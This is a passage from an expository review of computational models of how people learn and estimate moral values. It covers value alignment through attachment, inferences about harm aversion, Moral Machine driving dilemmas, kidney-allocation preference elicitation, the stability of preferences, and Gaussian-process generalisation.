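Learning was easier in the simulation than it is in childhood. Even 500 observations averaged 25 per agent, although the outsiders supplied far fewer. The choices were also fairly consistent. With $\beta$ at 5, an agent picks the better option more than 99% of the time when the options differ by one unit of utility, so only close decisions were noisy. The learner's hypotheses also included the true principles.

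### Adopting other people's values

Knowing what other people value does not settle what the learner herself will value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways in which she sets her own weights. The first, external alignment, moves her towards the values of the people she cares about. She chooses her weights $w_L$ to maximise

$$U_{\text{external}} = -\sum_i \alpha_{Li} \sum_p \left(w^p_L - w^p_i\right)^2$$

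The inner sum measures how far her weights are from person $i$'s, and the outer sum counts that distance more heavily the more she values $i$. If her current moral weights are held fixed, the solution is an average of other people's weights:

$$w^p_L = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_{Li}\, w^p_i}{\sum_i \alpha_{Li}}$$

Suppose a girl puts a moral weight of 1 on her mother and 0.1 on each of five neighbours. Her mother gives kin a weight of 0.4, and each neighbour gives kin 0.1. The girl adopts a weight for kin of (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5, or 0.3. If she were less attached to her mother and gave her a moral weight of only 0.25, she would adopt 0.2.

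The process can then repeat. A child may begin by valuing only her mother and so take on her mother's values. If her mother cares about the in-group, the child starts to value its other members too, and their values begin to influence hers. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to a caregiver ended up with that caregiver's values, while those with a weak attachment ended up close to their group's average.

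External alignment only averages the weights of the people a learner learns from, so it can't give her a higher weight on any principle than the highest among them. If nobody in a society cares much about outsiders, no child will learn to do so through external alignment. The averaging also uses a single best estimate of each person's weights, so a learner who has barely observed an outsider treats her guess about his values as if it were as reliable as her knowledge of her mother's.

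### Loving a saint and loving a sinner

Internal alignment, the second process, can produce values that nobody in the society held before. The learner compares how much she actually values each person, including any personal attachment, with how much her principles tell her to value them. She then changes her principles to reduce the mismatch:

$$U_{\text{internal}} = -\sum_i \left[\alpha_{Li} - \sum_p w^p_L\, f^p(L,i)\right]^2$$

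This is the same calculation as a least-squares regression, with her feelings about people as the data and the principles as the predictors. Suppose, in a simplified version with only two principles, that she puts a weight of 0.5 on her in-group and 0 on all people. She has nine fellow members and knows of ten outsiders. She then comes to love one outsider, with an attachment of 1. Her average valuation of outsiders is now 0.1, so the best fit raises her weight on all people to 0.1 and lowers her weight on the in-group to 0.4. Each fellow member still counts for 0.5, the sum of the two weights, but the nine outsiders she has no feelings about now count for 0.1 each.

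Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the two processes by contrasting someone who loves a saint with someone who loves a sinner. A prejudiced white man who comes to admire Martin Luther King Jr. can copy King's impartial values, which is external alignment. Huckleberry Finn grows attached to Jim, who has escaped from slavery and, in their telling, is not especially virtuous. Jim has no saintly values for Huck to copy, but Huck can stop treating race as a reason to value people less.

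In the paper's simulations of single learners, the outcome depends on whom the learner loves. A learner from a narrow-minded society who became attached to someone in her in-group moved weight from kin to the in-group. When she became attached to an outsider in the cooperative community, she moved towards indirect reciprocity. When she became attached to the "sinner", an outsider who didn't belong to that community either, her weight on concern for all people rose sharply, because no other principle could justify valuing him.

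Hatred had the opposite effect in another set of simulations, where the learner grew up in an impartial society and then acquired a negative attachment of −1 towards one person. If that person was in her in-group, the learner's values narrowed to kin and direct reciprocity. If the person was a cooperative outsider, the learner came to favour her in-group at the expense of everyone else.

One person can have so large an effect partly because the equation adds attachment to whatever value the principles already provide. Changing the principles therefore never closes the gap between that value and the total. If the woman in the two-principle example repeats the adjustment from her new weights, her friend counts for 1.1, and the best fit raises the weight on all people again, to 0.2. After five rounds she values outsiders and in-group members equally. In the full model, the requirement that the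 weights add up to one and the pull of other people's values limit this drift.

Many people would not feel any inconsistency here. A man can love his foreign wife more than other foreigners without thinking that his principles fail to explain something. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge this and describe other ways to resolve the inconsistency. A father with homophobic views who learns that his son is gay may become less prejudiced, but he may also decide that his son is an exception, or love him less. Their model represents only the first response.

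### Moral change across generations

The same two processes can change a whole society's values, because each generation learns from the one before. All the results on such change come from simulations that nobody fitted to historical data, so they show only what follows from the assumptions.

Introducing an impartial moral exemplar into a society of agents who mostly cared about kin and in-group shifted the society's values within one generation. The shift was larger when the exemplar influenced 75% of agents than when it influenced 25%. The change lasted, but it grew only if later generations also learned from the exemplar, as people do when they retell the lives of saints. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that a demagogue could narrow a society's values in the same way.

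They then removed the exemplar and let a fixed share of agents in each generation form one new attachment to someone other than their caregiver. When the program picked the other person at random, about half of the attachments were to outsiders. With a share of 5%, values hardly changed. With 15%, the society moved completely to impartial principles, but only after many generations. With 25%, impartial principles dominated after three generations.

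When agents instead formed attachments to those they met often, who were mostly in their own group, values changed much more slowly. Even with 25% of agents forming attachments, impartial principles took about ten generations to overtake the others. Without internal alignment, values barely moved at any rate of attachment. This is expected mathematically, since averaging alone doesn't tend to push a society in one direction.

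Another simulation started from an impartial society whose members formed attachments mostly within their own group. Their values did not narrow. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest a "moral ratchet", in which impartial people already value their in-group, so loving one of its members creates no inconsistency. This explanation doesn't quite fit their equation, in which any attachment creates a gap, so extra love for an in-group member should by itself raise the weight on the in-group at least a little. Perhaps the impartial values of everyone else kept the learners' values from shifting, or the few attachments to outsiders offset those within the group.

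The simulations across generations also did not test the ratchet against hatred, because they included only positive attachments. Hatred narrowed moral concern only in the simulations of single learners. A society in which some people fall in love with members of other groups, while others are victims of crimes by them, could move in either direction, and these simulations give no reason to expect progress on balance.

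### Predicting who will take money for shocks

Experiments support one part of this account, that people infer a moral weight from someone's choices. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, had participants predict the decisions of two "deciders", who were in fact computer simulations. In each decision, the decider could earn more money by giving another person more painful electric shocks. Participants made 50 predictions for each decider and learned after each one whether they were right. After every third prediction, they rated the decider from "nasty" to "nice" and said how certain they were.

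A single number $\kappa$, called harm aversion, determined how each decider chose. If the harmful option brings $\Delta m$ more money and $\Delta s$ more shocks, its value to the decider is

$$V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

The "bad" decider, with a $\kappa$ of 0.3, would accept about £0.43 for each extra shock, while the "good" one, with a $\kappa$ of 0.7, needed more than five times as much. In the first study, with 38 participants in a laboratory, the model's estimates of participants' final beliefs about $\kappa$ were 0.33 for the bad decider and 0.68 for the good one. In the second, 163 online participants entrusted about twice as much money to the good decider as to the bad one in a later game.

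The model that best described the predictions changed its learning rate as it went along. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, explain the idea. The learner has a current estimate $\mu$ of the decider's harm aversion and a degree of uncertainty $\sigma$ about it. When a prediction turns out to be wrong by $\delta$, the estimate moves in proportion to both:

$$\Delta\mu \propto \sigma\,\delta$$

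In simple reinforcement learning, the learner corrects a fixed fraction of the error, but a Bayesian learner corrects a larger fraction when she is less certain. For example, if a single observation is as uncertain as her starting belief, she moves halfway towards the first observation, a third of the way towards the second and a quarter of the way towards the third. If she suspects that the other person may be changing, she regains some uncertainty between observations and never stops learning. The model of the participants includes this regained uncertainty, called volatility.

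Siegel and colleagues compared their model, in which the learning rate changes, with one that had a single fixed rate and one that had separate fixed rates for good and bad news. In pooled data from 1,419 people, the evidence for the changing rate was as close to certain as their method could register. But they tested no other model with a changing rate, so they can't rule out other explanations, such as people simply paying more attention early on.

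People also departed from the Bayesian ideal. They were less certain about the bad decider than the good one and revised their beliefs about him more readily, even though the researchers had matched the sequences so that an ideal observer would learn about both equally fast. In the second study, they rated their uncertainty at 33 out of 100 for the bad decider and 24 for the good one. They showed no such difference when they predicted the scores of strong and weak basketball players.

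A separate group of 30 people expected a harm aversion of about 0.45, close to the midpoint between the two deciders, so a prior expectation that people are nice probably did not make the bad decider more surprising. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a threat increases uncertainty, which makes it easier to forgive the person if they later behave better. In a study of 364 people in which a decider's behaviour changed partway through, participants revised their ratings of the bad decider more than those of the good one when the behaviour improved. Across both deciders, though, they revised their ratings by about 22 points when behaviour worsened and only 11 when it improved.

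The online studies excluded many participants whose predictions were worse than chance, including about a third of those recruited for the second study. The pattern was similar without these exclusions.

Researchers have since given the task to other groups, including prisoners in *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior*. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Siegel, Curwell-Parry and colleagues, 2020) compared 43 people with the disorder to 106 without it. The model with a changing learning rate again described participants' predictions better than the two fixed-rate models. Compared with people without the disorder, the 20 patients who had not had a particular form of group therapy were more certain about the bad decider and slower to revise their beliefs. The 23 patients who had completed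 the therapy revised their beliefs faster than those 20. The therapy may have helped, but patients were not assigned to it at random, and those who found it unhelpful could leave.

All these experiments concern a single moral weight, the one placed on an anonymous stranger. None involved relatives or rival groups, so they don't show that people organise their knowledge of others around six principles or a group average. They also don't show whether learning about someone's values changes the learner's own. Yu and colleagues propose testing this directly by having participants make their own choices about money and shocks before and after learning about a role model. They mention an experiment by Stanley Milgram in which people gave weaker shocks when others present refused to go further. That could be external alignment, but the participants may simply have copied the others.

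### What six principles leave out

The model adds up welfare but ignores how evenly it is distributed. Suppose an agent puts the same moral weight on two strangers and can give them 4 units each, or give 8 to one and nothing to the other. Both options have the same utility, so the model predicts she will be indifferent, but many people would prefer the equal split.

Stanley and colleagues found that such preferences matter. In a second experiment, 73 students played dictator games with each other, and the researchers compared 526 formulas for how the students valued the outcomes. The best formula had separate terms for dislike of being behind the other player and dislike of being ahead. Most participants disliked being ahead more, but they initially expected others to dislike being behind more. A learner without these terms would have to attribute a choice made for equality to generosity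 or selfishness.

A single scale of welfare also can't easily explain people's choices. In the same dictator games, people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as the other player's. Yet Yu and colleagues report several studies in which people demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. The participants and stakes were different, but it's hard to see how one moral weight on strangers could produce both results. People may object to profiting from harm, which concerns the action rather than whose welfare counts. In brain imaging, those who were especially reluctant to shock others also showed a weaker response to money earned that way.

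Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues sketch an extension of their model that subtracts a penalty when an action breaks a rule, which would connect it to work on learning rules. They acknowledge that the model does not account for merit or proportionate punishment, and that the weights may depend on the situation. For example, a father may usually favour his daughter, but not when supervising her class on a school trip.

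Relationships in the model are also either present or absent, so a son and a distant cousin count equally as kin. The learner knows in advance which groups matter, but in real life people belong to many overlapping groups, and a child has to find out whether religion, nationality or the street she lives on makes a moral difference.

A learner with a fixed list of principles will explain all behaviour in terms of that list. If a nurse always helps whoever is in most need, a learner with the six principles would notice that she ignores family and group ties, and conclude that she puts a high weight on all people. The learner would predict her behaviour well in many cases. But if she had to choose between a desperate stranger and a comfortable one who would gain equally from her help, the learner would wrongly expect her to be indifferent.

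People may also differ in which formula best describes their choices, not only in their weights. Stanley and colleagues added a second formula, in which people judge payoffs as gains or losses from a middle value, and it fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the first. Still, the best single formula achieved about 95% of the improvement over chance that the researchers could get by choosing a separate formula for each person.

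## Estimating individuals' values in driving dilemmas and kidney allocation

The learners described so far were either simulated or had only one moral weight to estimate from a person's choices. Other researchers have tried to estimate a set of weights for each of many real people, using only a handful of answers from each. They have mostly asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, or which of two patients should receive a kidney.

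The driving dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge what a self-driving car should do. By October 2017 it had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people. A typical session has 13 dilemmas. In each, the car can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills some characters and spares others. The characters include men, women, children, doctors, dogs and cats. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing on a green or red light.

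*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) adapted Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' theory of weighted principles to these data. Later models predict the answers in other ways, but researchers still use the 2018 paper's method of describing a dilemma.

### From characters to choices

The 2018 model first translates the characters into more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as both "female" and "doctor". A grid of ones and zeros records which of 18 features apply to each of 24 characters and circumstances. Each respondent has a weight $w_k$ for each feature $k$. If an outcome spares $n_k$ characters with that feature, its utility is the weighted sum, and the logistic choice rule gives the probability of swerving:

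$$u = \sum_k w_k\,n_k \qquad P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{\text{swerve}}-u_{\text{stay}})}}$$

Suppose a respondent's weights are 1.2 for "young", 0.4 for "doctor", 0.2 for "female" and −0.6 for "crossing on red". Swerving would spare a girl who is crossing on red, for a utility of 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.8. Staying on course would spare a female doctor, for a utility of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The model predicts that the respondent will swerve with probability 0.55. If the girl were crossing on green, the probability would be 0.69.

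The model assigns weights to features, so it can predict how a respondent will treat a girl even if all the children in the respondent's earlier dilemmas were boys.

### Pulling each person towards the group

Eight answers can't settle 18 weights. The model therefore relies on partial pooling, and assumes that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, follow a normal distribution around the group's average. For a single weight, let $\mu$ be the group average and $\tau^2$ the variance within the group. Let $y$ be the estimate from one person's own answers, and $s^2$ its sampling variance, meaning how much that estimate would vary if she answered a different set of dilemmas. The pooled estimate is then

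$$\hat{w} = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + y/s^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2}$$

Suppose the average weight a group gives to sparing the young is 1, with a variance of 1, and the estimate from one woman's answers alone is 3. If the sampling variance of her estimate is 1, her answers and the group average count equally, and the pooled estimate is 2. If it is 0.25, her answers count four times as much as the group average, and the pooled estimate is 2.6. Sampling variance falls roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so if eight answers gave a variance of 1, it would take about 32 to reach 0.25.

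| Answers from the woman | Sampling variance | Share of the estimate that comes from her own answers | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 80% | 2.6 |
| 128 | 0.06 | 94% | 2.9 |

How much people in the group differ matters as much as the number of answers. If the variance in her country were higher, at 4, eight answers would be enough for an estimate of 2.6, because a weight of 3 would not be unusual there.

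The model also learns which weights are correlated. People who care a lot about sparing infants probably also care about sparing pregnant women. Suppose the weights on the young and on pregnant women each have an average of 1 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If the woman's eight answers raise the estimate of her weight on the young from 1 to 2, they also raise the estimate of her weight on pregnant women from 1 to 1.8, even though she hasn't judged a dilemma involving a pregnant woman.

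### Predicting five answers from eight

To test the model, the researchers took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people and treated each sample as one group. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. They repeated this with three simpler models.

| Simpler model | What it leaves out | What the full model's advantage suggests |
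|---|---|---|
| One weight per character, shared by everyone | Abstract features and individual differences | Features and individual weights help together |
| One weight per feature, shared by everyone | Individual differences | People weigh the same features differently |
| Separate feature weights for each person, with no group | What other people's answers reveal | Pooling helps when each person gives few answers |

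With more respondents, the full model and both shared-weight models became more accurate. The model that treated each person separately did not improve, because it cannot use other people's answers. Of the two shared-weight models, the one with features did better, which the researchers attribute to abstraction. They report these results only as curves on a graph, without percentages, so the results rank the components but don't clearly show how much each one adds.

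None of the simpler models kept the group average while dropping the correlations between weights, so the test also can't show whether the correlations help. And it was a fairly easy test of new cases, because the five dilemmas that were new to the model used the same characters as the first eight and people answered them in the same sitting.

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) rebuilt the model on different data, partly because visitors to a game-like website might not take the dilemmas seriously. The data came from a German experiment in which 201 people completed a series of drives in virtual reality. In 24 test scenes, each person chose which of two lanes to drive into, with figures such as a boy, an old man or a kneeling man in the way. The rebuilt model predicted 82% of choices and did better than both a version without individual weights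 and one that weighted every feature equally.

Sivill was mainly interested in the priors. Under a normal distribution, the model pulls an extreme person's estimate towards the average by the same fraction as anyone else's. If someone's own answers suggested a weight of 9, with a sampling variance of 1, the earlier formula would move it to 5. A distribution with heavier tails allows for a few people who really are that unusual, so it moves their estimates less. Sivill tried one of these, along with a weaker assumption about how much people differ. The weaker assumption clearly improved the predictions. Adding the heavy-tailed distribution produced the best result on one split of the data, but less consistent results across splits.

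The most accurate version used what people said about their values. Participants rated their agreement with general statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others". Sivill averaged each person's ratings with the group's weights to get that person's starting point, and accuracy rose to 85.5%, although it varied a good deal between splits. Because participants gave the ratings after driving, they may have been describing what they had just done. Still, asking people directly may be an easy way to improve a guess based on only a few choices.

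### Slow answers and close calls

A choice shows which outcome someone preferred but gives little indication of how strongly, and response times may help with this. In a separate analysis, *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* examined 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States, leaving out any that took more than two minutes. Respondents answered faster when the model's probability of swerving was further from 0.5, which was the measure of the model's certainty about their choice.

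This supports the model, because the researchers fitted the weights to the choices alone and the weights also predicted something about the timing. But the evidence is correlational. Dilemmas with more characters take longer to read, and they may also tend to be more evenly balanced.

If the relationship holds, a learner could use response times to help estimate a person's values. Suppose one respondent spares a child over an adult in two seconds, and another makes the same choice after thirty. The slower choice suggests that the two outcomes had similar utilities for that person, so the learner should raise its estimate of the weight on children less for the second respondent than for the first. Kim's 2018 master's thesis on the same data, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, treats response time as one of three routes to learning someone's values quickly. The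 other two are abstraction and the relationship between individuals and their society.

### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

The 2018 model assumes that each feature adds the same amount to an outcome's utility regardless of its other features. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths tested this assumption in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), using about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car threatened two sets of pedestrians. They compared weighted sums of features with a neural network, which can learn any combination of them. They trained each model on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest.

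A model that gave every character the same weight predicted 57.1% of decisions, and one with a separate weight for each character predicted 73.2%. Adding penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve raised this to 76.3%. The neural network reached 77.4%. On average, then, the best of these weighted sums was only about one percentage point worse. But in some kinds of dilemma, it got the majority's choice wrong or missed how one-sided it was:

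| Choice | People who spared the first | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 78% | 41% | 80% |
| Old woman crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 67% | 31% | 62% |
| Man, or boy | 11% | 42% | 10% |
| Old woman, or younger woman | 26% | 48% | 27% |

The weighted sum had learned large penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve, and it applied them in full even when the choice was between a person and a cat. People seem to have seen these cases as a choice between a human and an animal, in which traffic rules hardly mattered. They also cared much more about age when it was the main difference between the two sides.

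Agrawal and colleagues fixed most of this by adding six features that describe the comparison as a whole, such as whether it sets humans against animals or old against young. Accuracy rose to 77.1%. The improved model is still a weighted sum, so a modeller can defend additive weights by choosing better features. But it is hard to know which features to add. Agrawal and colleagues found two of theirs by looking for the dilemmas where the neural network did better, and even the improved model missed that people often stopped favouring humans over animals when all the humans were criminals.

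None of these models has separate weights for each person. If 78% of people would spare the pregnant woman, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right at most 78% of the time. The ceiling of about 77% therefore partly reflects disagreement between people. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) reached a similar figure with a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, which predicted 77% of Moral Machine decisions.

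*ConjointNet* (2025) combines linear and non-linear parts in one model and tests it on about 15 million Moral Machine dilemmas. It also notes that the website did not fully randomise its dilemmas, so some features may have appeared together more often than by chance. This makes it harder to tell which features influenced people's choices.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses additive weights, however, and represents each of 137 countries by 24 of them. It fits every country separately and leaves out those with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas. Partial pooling might have kept those countries in, with estimates close to the average of the others.

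### Choosing the next question

A tool meant to learn one doctor's or patient's values can't ask its questions at random, as a website with millions of visitors can, because people get tired of dilemmas. Much of the work on this problem concerns kidney allocation. An available kidney is often compatible with several patients. Participants in these studies see two fictional patients who differ in features such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependents and their time on the waiting list, and decide who should get the kidney.

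In active learning, the computer asks about one pair of patients, uses the answer to update its estimate of the person's values, and then picks the next pair whose answer should be most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of picking that pair. The simpler one finds the single set of weights that best fits the answers so far, and asks about the two patients whose scores under those weights are closest.

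The Bayesian method considers many hypotheses about the person's values and asks the question on which they disagree most. Let $p_h$ be the probability that she chooses patient A if hypothesis $h$ is true, and $\bar{p}$ the predictive probability, averaged over the hypotheses. Let $H$ be the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even chance. The expected information from the question is

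$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \sum_h P(h \mid d)\,H(p_h)$$

Suppose the computer gives equal probability to two hypotheses: that a woman cares mostly about time on the waiting list, or that she cares mostly about dependents.

| Pair of patients | Probability of A if she cares about waiting time | Probability of A if she cares about dependents | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has waited longer, B has more dependents | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
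| A has waited much longer and has slightly more dependents | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.09 bits |
| A is far ahead on both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A and B are the same on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The computer's predictions of her answers are equally uncertain for the pairs in the top and bottom rows, but only her answer to the top row would provide information about her values. In the bottom row, A and B are the same, so she would choose at random whatever her values are.

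Keswani and colleagues argue that active learning assumes that a person's preferences are stable, that the model can represent them, and that her answers aren't too noisy. They tested active learning on simulated people who violated each assumption, using 3 to 15 features and up to 50 questions, and compared it with asking random questions.

In one set of simulations, the person's weights changed partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 more answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. Unlike random questions, an active method's questions depend on earlier answers, so after the change they keep refining an estimate of values the person no longer holds.

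The advantage of active learning shrank or disappeared when the simulated person used a decision tree or relied on features the model didn't have. The Bayesian method still beat asking random questions when the weights were fixed and only the answers were noisy, but it usually had no advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next.

Many of these problems have technical remedies. A modeller can give old answers less influence, allow features to interact, or include both trees and weighted sums in the hypothesis space. But as Keswani and colleagues note, most remedies require knowing in advance which problem to expect. A modeller who discards early answers in case the respondent changed their mind loses useful data if the respondent was consistent. The results also come entirely from simulated people, so how much these problems matter depends on how real people answer.

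### When the same person answers differently

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs were repeated across sessions, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would be less likely to notice. In the larger of the two studies, 52 of the 82 participants gave enough answers to analyse.

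On three of the repeated pairs, nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, and participants gave their usual answer more than 98% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86–88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues put the overall rate of changed answers on controversial cases at about 10–18%. They cite an earlier study in which 8–20% of participants changed their verdict on whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more.

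Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, participants took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, for instance 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one controversial pair. The best predictor of stability was how different the two patients seemed to the participant. Boerstler and colleagues fitted additive weights to each person's answers, and people were more stable on the controversial pairs whose patients scored further apart under those weights, with a correlation of 0.43.

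A noisy choice rule predicts that people will sometimes answer the same question differently. If someone's weights put one patient ahead by 1.8 units, a logistic function gives her an 86% chance of choosing that patient. On this view, her values are constant and only her answers vary, so the model can average over the variation. She might also be nearly indifferent between the patients and see no reason to give the same answer every time. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the choice matters to the patients, and it would be troubling if a temporary mood decided which of them got the kidney.

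Other results suggest that the weights themselves may change. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with about 73% for models of two different people. This seems to imply that a person's judgments in one session match their own judgments in another only slightly more often than they match a stranger's.

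But the comparison is not quite even, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of one person used a single session each. Having far less data makes a model's predictions more erratic, which lowers agreement. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed a fixed set of rules, models of different sessions still agreed on only about 89% of pairs. The fitting alone could therefore account for about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement between sessions. The remaining 9 might come from changes in people's values, noise in their answers, or both.

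Comparing answers to the repeated pairs could help to separate these explanations, because participants in the larger study saw each pair twice in every session. If a participant's answers differ as often within a session as between sessions, the noise is probably momentary. If her answers agree within each session but change between sessions, her weights have probably shifted.

In either case, instability is a problem for active learning. The questions that best reveal where someone draws the line are often close calls, which people answer least consistently. Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking important questions more than once, on different days. They consider a single survey adequate when 80–90% stability is enough or the answers are likely to be clear. Their participants were mostly in the United States and had no personal stake in the decisions, so doctors and patients might be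 either more consistent or less.

### Rules that are not weighted sums

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate kidneys. Each participant considered three pairs of patients and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from the controversial cases in Boerstler and colleagues' study.

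Ten of the 20 described thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One explained that whether one child or two would lose a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought that a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Several ignored any difference they considered too small.

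Ignoring small differences sounds harmless, but it can produce preferences that no utility function can describe. One participant said that years of life came first, and that dependents mattered only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 16 | 1 |
| Cara | 12 | 2 |

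Ana and Ben are within five years of each other, so the rule chooses Ben, who has a dependent. Between Ben and Cara, it chooses Cara for the same reason. But Ana would gain eight years more than Cara, so the rule chooses Ana over Cara. These preferences form a cycle. A utility function gives each patient a score, and ranking patients by score can't produce a cycle, so even a very flexible utility function would get at least one of the three choices wrong.

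There is still a good case for weighted sums. They can capture many of the rules people described if they use better features. For example, "has any dependents" can replace the number of dependents, and "has young children" can replace an interaction with age. When Boerstler and colleagues added the patients' actual feature values to a model that used only the differences between patients, the fit did not improve. Many interviewees also said that weighing features was the closest match to how they decided, though none could give exact weights.

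The best choice of model also depends on the amount of data. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, weighted sums did very well on samples the size of a large laboratory experiment, and the neural network outperformed them only with more than about 100,000 decisions. No individual will answer that many questions about kidney allocation. With 50 answers from one person, a simple model that is slightly wrong may well predict better than a flexible one that fits the noise.

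The interviews also record how people explain their choices, which may not be how they make them. If Haidt is right that people mostly come up with moral reasons after reaching a verdict, a participant's simple rule about dependents could have been made up afterwards to justify an intuitive choice. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out considerations that participants didn't mention.

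How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A weighted sum with good features may be enough to forecast someone's answers. But a person who lets a system decide on her behalf may also want it to decide for the same reasons she would. One interviewee worried about AI systems that "don't have my thought process". A model that predicts nine out of ten of a person's answers correctly could still leave out a threshold she considers essential, and so be wrong whenever that threshold determines her answer.

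Keswani and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by applying explicit rules first and using a weighted sum for cases the rules don't settle. They had only three pairs per interviewee, so they couldn't test whether this predicts better. A fair test would fit both kinds of model to the same people and compare their predictions on answers not used for fitting, particularly where a person's stated rule and the weighted sum disagree.

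Someone also has to write the list of features that any such model needs. Sivill tried the 2018 model on a more varied set of 20 dilemmas, with subjects ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, and had to invent new features to describe them. Predictions improved as the number of features rose to seven and then got worse. With eleven features, the fitting procedure did not converge.

### Values that form during the questioning

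Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds during the conversation. Two changed their view on whether dependents should count after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's ability to work was irrelevant, then found that it influenced their decision "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because it might indicate quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their answer.

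Values that change during questioning are a deeper problem than noisy answers. More questions will improve the estimate if a person's answers vary around fixed values. But if she is still working out her values as she answers, her early answers are evidence about a view she no longer holds, and the questions may have helped to change it. Most people have not thought about kidney allocation before a researcher asks them, so they may have no settled weights to estimate.

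Modellers can let a person's estimated weights drift from one answer to the next by adding volatility, as Siegel and colleagues did in their model of character judgments. Older answers then count for less, so the model needs more answers to estimate the weights with the same certainty.

People's values may also have changed less than it seems. In their 2024 paper, Keswani and colleagues distinguish people's general values, which other researchers have found to be fairly stable, from how people apply them to particular cases. The interviewee who reconsidered the ability to work may have cared about quality of life all along and only then seen that the two were connected. In that case, a model with a weight on quality of life would have needed no revision, although its designers would have had to think of including that weight.

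But a model that tracks change doesn't show which of a person's views it should act on. If different questions would have led her to different weights, the model's final estimate partly reflects the questionnaire. Keswani and colleagues think discussion may give a better picture of what people finally prefer, and propose adding short interviews to surveys. The interviewer's questions could also influence the outcome. Researchers could test for these effects by randomly assigning people to different opening questions or interviewers, then giving everyone the same final cases. If the groups' answers differed, the way people were questioned would have affected the values being measured.

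## Carrying judgments over to similar actions and contexts

A weighted sum of features can extend someone's judgments to a new case only after a modeller has listed the features. Nobody has such a list for everyday actions like refusing to pay a taxi driver or taking a day off from a diet. Another approach uses the similarity between actions. The robot that stole candy, for instance, could infer from its owner's objection that stealing a coin is probably wrong too, without a theory of what the two thefts have in common.

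Gaussian process regression carries judgments over to similar actions by Bayesian inference. Each hypothesis gives every action a score, and the prior favours hypotheses that give similar scores to similar actions. The learner measures similarity with a kernel, a function that takes two actions and returns a number. This number is the covariance of the two actions' scores under the prior, meaning how strongly the learner expects them to be high or low together.

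### How far a judgment spreads

Let an action's score measure how much better or worse it is than average, and let every action have a similarity of 1 to itself. Let $y$ be the list of scores for the known actions, $K$ the table of similarities among them, and $k$ the list of their similarities to a new action. If the feedback is exact, the forecast for the new action is

$$\hat{y} = k^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

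With two known actions that have a similarity of $c$ to each other and the same similarity $s$ to the new action, this becomes

$$\hat{y} = \frac{s\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + c}$$

Suppose the owner has scored one action −40 and another −20, and the two actions have a similarity of 0.2. If a new action has a similarity of 0.6 to each, its forecast score is 0.6 × (−60) / 1.2, or −30. If its similarity to each is only 0.1, the forecast is −5.

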